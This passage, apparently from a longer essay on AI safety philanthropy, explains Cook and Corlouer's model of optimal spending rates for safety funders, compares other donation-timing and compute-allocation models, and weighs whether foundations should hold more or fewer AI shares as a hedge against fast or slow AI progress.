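In a 2022 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Cook and Corlouer tried to calculate the best spending rate. In their model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety and decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence over AI developers. The deadline is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.

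With their best guesses filled in, the funder's money M, research R and influence I change each year as follows:

- change in M = rM − x − y
- change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R
- change in I = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x is the year's spending on research and y is the year's spending on influence. Unspent money grows at rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The power of 0.3 means doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. The factor c shrinks as influence gets more expensive, and the last terms in the lower two lines account for the ageing of research and the fading of influence.

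Research and influence together make up preparedness, S. Having more of one partly makes up for having less of the other. If AGI arrives in year t, the chance that it goes well follows the S-shaped curve:

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness at which success is as likely as failure, and k sets how steep the curve is. The funder chooses the spending plan that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

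where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t. U is therefore the chance of success averaged over all the possible dates, with later dates counting slightly less. The discount d, 2% a year, mostly allows for other catastrophes that might happen first.

The table gives the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Safety is of medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
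|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

"Easy" means a 25% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, "medium" means 10% and "hard" means 4%. The figures are approximate, and Cook and Corlouer also give the bottom-right figure as 6.5%. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3% a year.

Harder problems call for faster spending if AGI is close, but slower spending if it is far away. A funder on the flat bottom of the curve gains little from small amounts of progress. If AGI is almost thirty years away, the funder can save until it has enough to reach the steep part, but savings have little time to grow in eight years, so it has to spend them.

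The spending rate for 2050 is low partly because a dollar left invested for twenty years becomes several dollars. That doesn't mean a dollar does less good if AI comes late. Precise timing also matters less on long timelines. The best plan beats spending a flat 4% a year by 39% with a 2030 median and safety problems of medium difficulty, but by less than 2% with a 2050 median and hard problems.

### When the model favours waiting for a slow world

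In the model, a funder who expects AGI by 2030 rarely does more good by deciding that nothing can be done by then and saving for 2045. One reason is that the first dollars spent in any year achieve the most. If results grow with spending to the power of 0.3, the first fifth of a year's research budget produces about 60% of that year's results, so a funder who spends nothing for several years misses the most productive spending in each of them. Another reason is the even chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and the savings are never used.

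Cook and Corlouer did find a case in which saving is the better choice, but its conditions are demanding. The chance of success must be very low now but rise steeply once the funder reaches a level of preparedness that it could afford within a few decades. Other catastrophes must be unlikely in the meantime, and influence must either stay fairly cheap or matter little. In their example, the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately is 0.1%, the discount rate is 0.5% a year, and research can largely replace influence. These conditions resemble the view that the situation is nearly hopeless if AI progress is fast. The model gives no reason to wait if the situation is also nearly hopeless when progress is slow.

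Even a funder who expects AGI around 2050 should spend quickly if research can't replace influence, and influence either fades fast or soon becomes very expensive.

### Leaving out other people's research

The model has no term for research done without the funder's money, so it can't show how crowded the field would become if AI progress were slow. Even if universities and governments solved most of the problem by 2045, the funder in the model would still spend as though all progress depended on its own money.

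A funder can partly correct for this by raising the discount d, treating the chance that others solve the problem like the chance of a catastrophe that makes the funder's work irrelevant. Success after three years counts 1.3 times as much as success after fifteen at a discount of 2% a year, and 3.3 times as much at 10%. A higher discount therefore favours spending sooner. *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens 2020) similarly finds that faster growth in outside spending favours giving now. But a discount treats others' success as sudden and complete, when in practice they would probably solve some problems and not others.

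Cook and Corlouer suggest adding outside research to the equation for R, or using a different model in which the funder only speeds up progress that would happen anyway. Either change would lower the value of a dollar in slow worlds. The size of the drop would depend on how much of the same work outsiders would do.

Several inputs are also out of date. The model starts with $4 billion for AI safety, roughly 15% of the wealth that effective altruist donors then had. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and vanished when FTX collapsed a few weeks later. By contrast, the pledge by Anthropic's founders alone was worth $112 billion at the price of the November share sale, according to the Associated Press, though much of it may go to other causes. Forecasts of AGI have also changed since October 2022, when the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus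 was 2040.

If the funder gets six months' clear warning of AGI and can spend a tenth of its money in that time, its expected success rises by 36%. But Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling last-minute research money would produce only about 3.5% more research, partly because panic might waste effort and the most useful technical work might be possible only in highly secure places. That old guess is probably much too low if a funder can rent AI systems that do useful research outside those places. Money would then be worth more under fast AI progress than they thought.

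### Other models of when to give

An earlier, simpler model gave much lower spending rates. In it, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend. The best rate is about 5% a year if the median date for AGI is ten years away, and at most 3% a year if it is around 2050. The main difference is that money left over after a good outcome still has value in this model, whereas in Cook and Corlouer's it has none. In an earlier draft that gave leftover money no value, the best rate was also much higher. This suggests that a funder's best spending rate depends partly on whether it has other uses for the money.

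*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) starts from the rule of thumb that a donor who knew the date of the singularity would give an equal amount every year until then, since early gifts can compound and later ones can draw on better information. A donor who thought it equally likely to come in five years or ten would give 15% of the starting sum each year for five years, then 5% a year for the next five. With a median of seven years and a realistic spread of dates, the donor would give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. The rule does not account for how much good a dollar does under each timeline.

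Dickens left out investment returns, and a reader objected that funds betting on AI, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness fund, might earn 50% to 100% a year. Dickens replied that shares that have done unusually well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. By the end of July, CNBC was reporting that heavy losses had forced the Situational Awareness fund to sell its public shares, according to nightsky81 (2026), in *nightsky81's Shortform*.

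*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models when an AI company should move computing power from its customers to safety research. In the main case, the company should do this early, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if AI is less dangerous to begin with. The same budget removes 24 percentage points of risk in the more dangerous case and 11 in the other, which fits Greenblatt's view that safety work has more leverage in riskier worlds. But these are the effects of a whole programme, and the effect of one more dollar might not follow the same pattern.

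### Whether AI shares make a good hedge

In Cook and Corlouer's model, money grows at the same rate whether AI comes early or late, so the model can't help a foundation choose between shares. Another model from 2022, designed for that choice, compares putting an investor's next dollar into a basket of AI shares with putting it into a broad portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. The better option depends on how the value of money changes with AI progress.

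One assumption is that money does more good in proportion to the speed of AI progress, because other people have less time to find the same ideas. That is the fast-world view. AI shares then beat a portfolio of the world's shares and bonds only if they follow AI progress closely enough:

| Yearly variation in AI progress (standard deviation) | Correlation with AI progress that the shares need |
|---|---|
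| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is enough |

Estimates of the variation ranged from 4% to 20%. Across American industries, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share prices was only 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 after market-wide movements were removed. So even this assumption gave only a weak case for holding extra AI shares. They did worse than a more ambitious portfolio with a higher expected return, even with optimistic inputs.

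The other assumption, which is closer to the case for slow worlds, is that money compounds until transformative AI arrives and each dollar has a small and diminishing chance of solving the problem. Under this assumption, holding extra AI shares gave worse results for every plausible set of inputs. High returns are more useful the longer they can compound. An extra percentage point a year adds about 3% to an endowment over three years and 16% over fifteen. Shares that do best when AI comes early have their highest returns when there is the least time left for compounding.

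However, this result doesn't support betting against AI companies. It applies to an investor's next dollar, given that existing donors held a poor mix of assets. If donors could rearrange all their assets at once, they would still put between 4% and 16% in AI shares under the same assumption. The assumption also covers only one advantage of slow worlds, the growth of investments, and leaves out the growth of research fields.

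A third possibility came closer to justifying a bet on slow progress. Suppose AI goes well only if researchers first finish a fixed but unknown amount of work. Faster progress might then make success so unlikely that an extra dollar achieves less. The model's author set this possibility aside because the answer depended almost entirely on guesses about how much work is needed. They were 70% confident that safety donors shouldn't move their next dollar into AI shares as a hedge, and put a 20% chance on having missed something critical.

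AI shares may follow AI progress more closely now than in 2022, because investors can buy companies such as Anthropic that earn nearly all their revenue from AI. But the shares still don't follow it closely. *Most donors get risk wrong* reports that chip and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in value in July 2026, in the middle of the year in which, by METR's account, the speed of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled. A foundation that had bought those shares as insurance against fast AI would have lost money just as AI sped up.

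### What each side should own

| Where a dollar does most good | What to hold | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fast worlds | More AI shares than the market holds | The foundation may not be able to sell and spend in time |
| Middle worlds | A broad portfolio | No common investment pays most if AI arrives in the mid-2030s |
| Slow worlds | Fewer AI shares than the market holds | The foundation falls behind if AI companies prosper anyway |

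When AI progress is fast, owning AI shares helps only if takeoff leaves time to spend the gains, the foundation can buy shares in the companies driving it, and those shares rise in price early enough. One large safety donor who owns part of Anthropic has said that investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds doesn't work well on very short timelines, because the shares are hard to sell. Anthropic's listing will ease that problem once the restrictions on selling end.

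A foundation that wants to have more money if AI progress is slow can own fewer shares in AI companies, which is less risky than betting against them. A bet against a share can lose more than the original stake, because there is no limit to how far the price can rise. Selling shares the foundation already owns carries no such risk.

Other donors' holdings also matter. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026) considers an 80% fall in the value of the leading AI companies within two years. One commenter said that the AI model Claude put the chance of this at 10%. Another wondered whether the loss would matter much, since funding might be worth far less in that scenario. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* takes the opposite view, that donors heavily invested in AI will be poor when AI goes badly and the need for money is greatest.

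Both could be right about different crashes. If shares fall because AI has disappointed, the danger is further off, but a dollar may still do more good because other safety donors have lost money too. If shares fall because AI has caused a disaster, safety work may be urgent, but there may be little time to do it. Many safety donors' wealth is already tied to AI, so a foundation with no firm view on whether AI progress will be fast or slow has some reason to invest less in AI than they do.

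### The two-world example with the values reversed

In the earlier example of the foundation with $100 million, asset F was worth $150 million in a fast world and $50 million in a slow one, asset S did the opposite, and cash produced 150 million units of good. If a dollar does twice as much good in the fast world instead of the slow one, F and S change places:

- Asset F: ½ × 150 × 2 + ½ × 50 × 1 = 175
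- Asset S: ½ × 50 × 2 + ½ × 150 × 1 = 125

A foundation that chooses the wrong side ends up 17% worse off than if it had held cash. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely, all three choices have an expected value of 150. If it is 60% confident that money does more good in slow worlds, S has an expected value of 0.6 × 175 + 0.4 × 125 = 155, only 3.3% more than cash. Over five years, fees or lower returns of 0.7% a year would cancel that gain.

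The gain also shrinks if leverage differs less between the worlds. If a dollar does only 10% more good in the slow world, S beats cash by 2.4%, even if the foundation is certain of the difference. Real assets also seldom follow AI progress as closely as S does. If S rises or falls by 10% instead of 50%, the gain from a twofold difference in leverage is 3.3% for a foundation that is certain of it and 0.7% for one that is 60% confident.

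A foundation has to weigh these gains against the slower typical growth that comes from holding a few similar shares. A broad portfolio might typically grow by 5% a year, with a standard deviation of 15% in its yearly returns. An AI portfolio with the same average return but twice the standard deviation would typically grow by only about 1.6% a year, because a gain doesn't fully make up for a loss of the same percentage, and the shortfall is greater when the swings are larger. After ten years, $100 million would typically have become $163 million in the broad portfolio and $117 million in the AI one. The average outcome is the same for both, but much of the AI portfolio's average comes from a few very large gains.

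In one of Cook and Corlouer's cases, the chance of success is about 32% with the money available in 2022, 22% with half as much and 39% with half as much again. On these figures, if the whole field staked half its money on such a bet at fair odds, the average chance of success would fall by about 1.5 percentage points. The bet would be worth making only if money did at least 1.4 times as much good in the world where the bet paid off as in the world where it lost.

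A single foundation with $100 million can take more investment risk than the field as a whole can, because its losses barely change the field's total spending. But this is less true if a few organisations depend on its grants, since a bad year in the markets could force them to lay off researchers whom nobody else is ready to hire.
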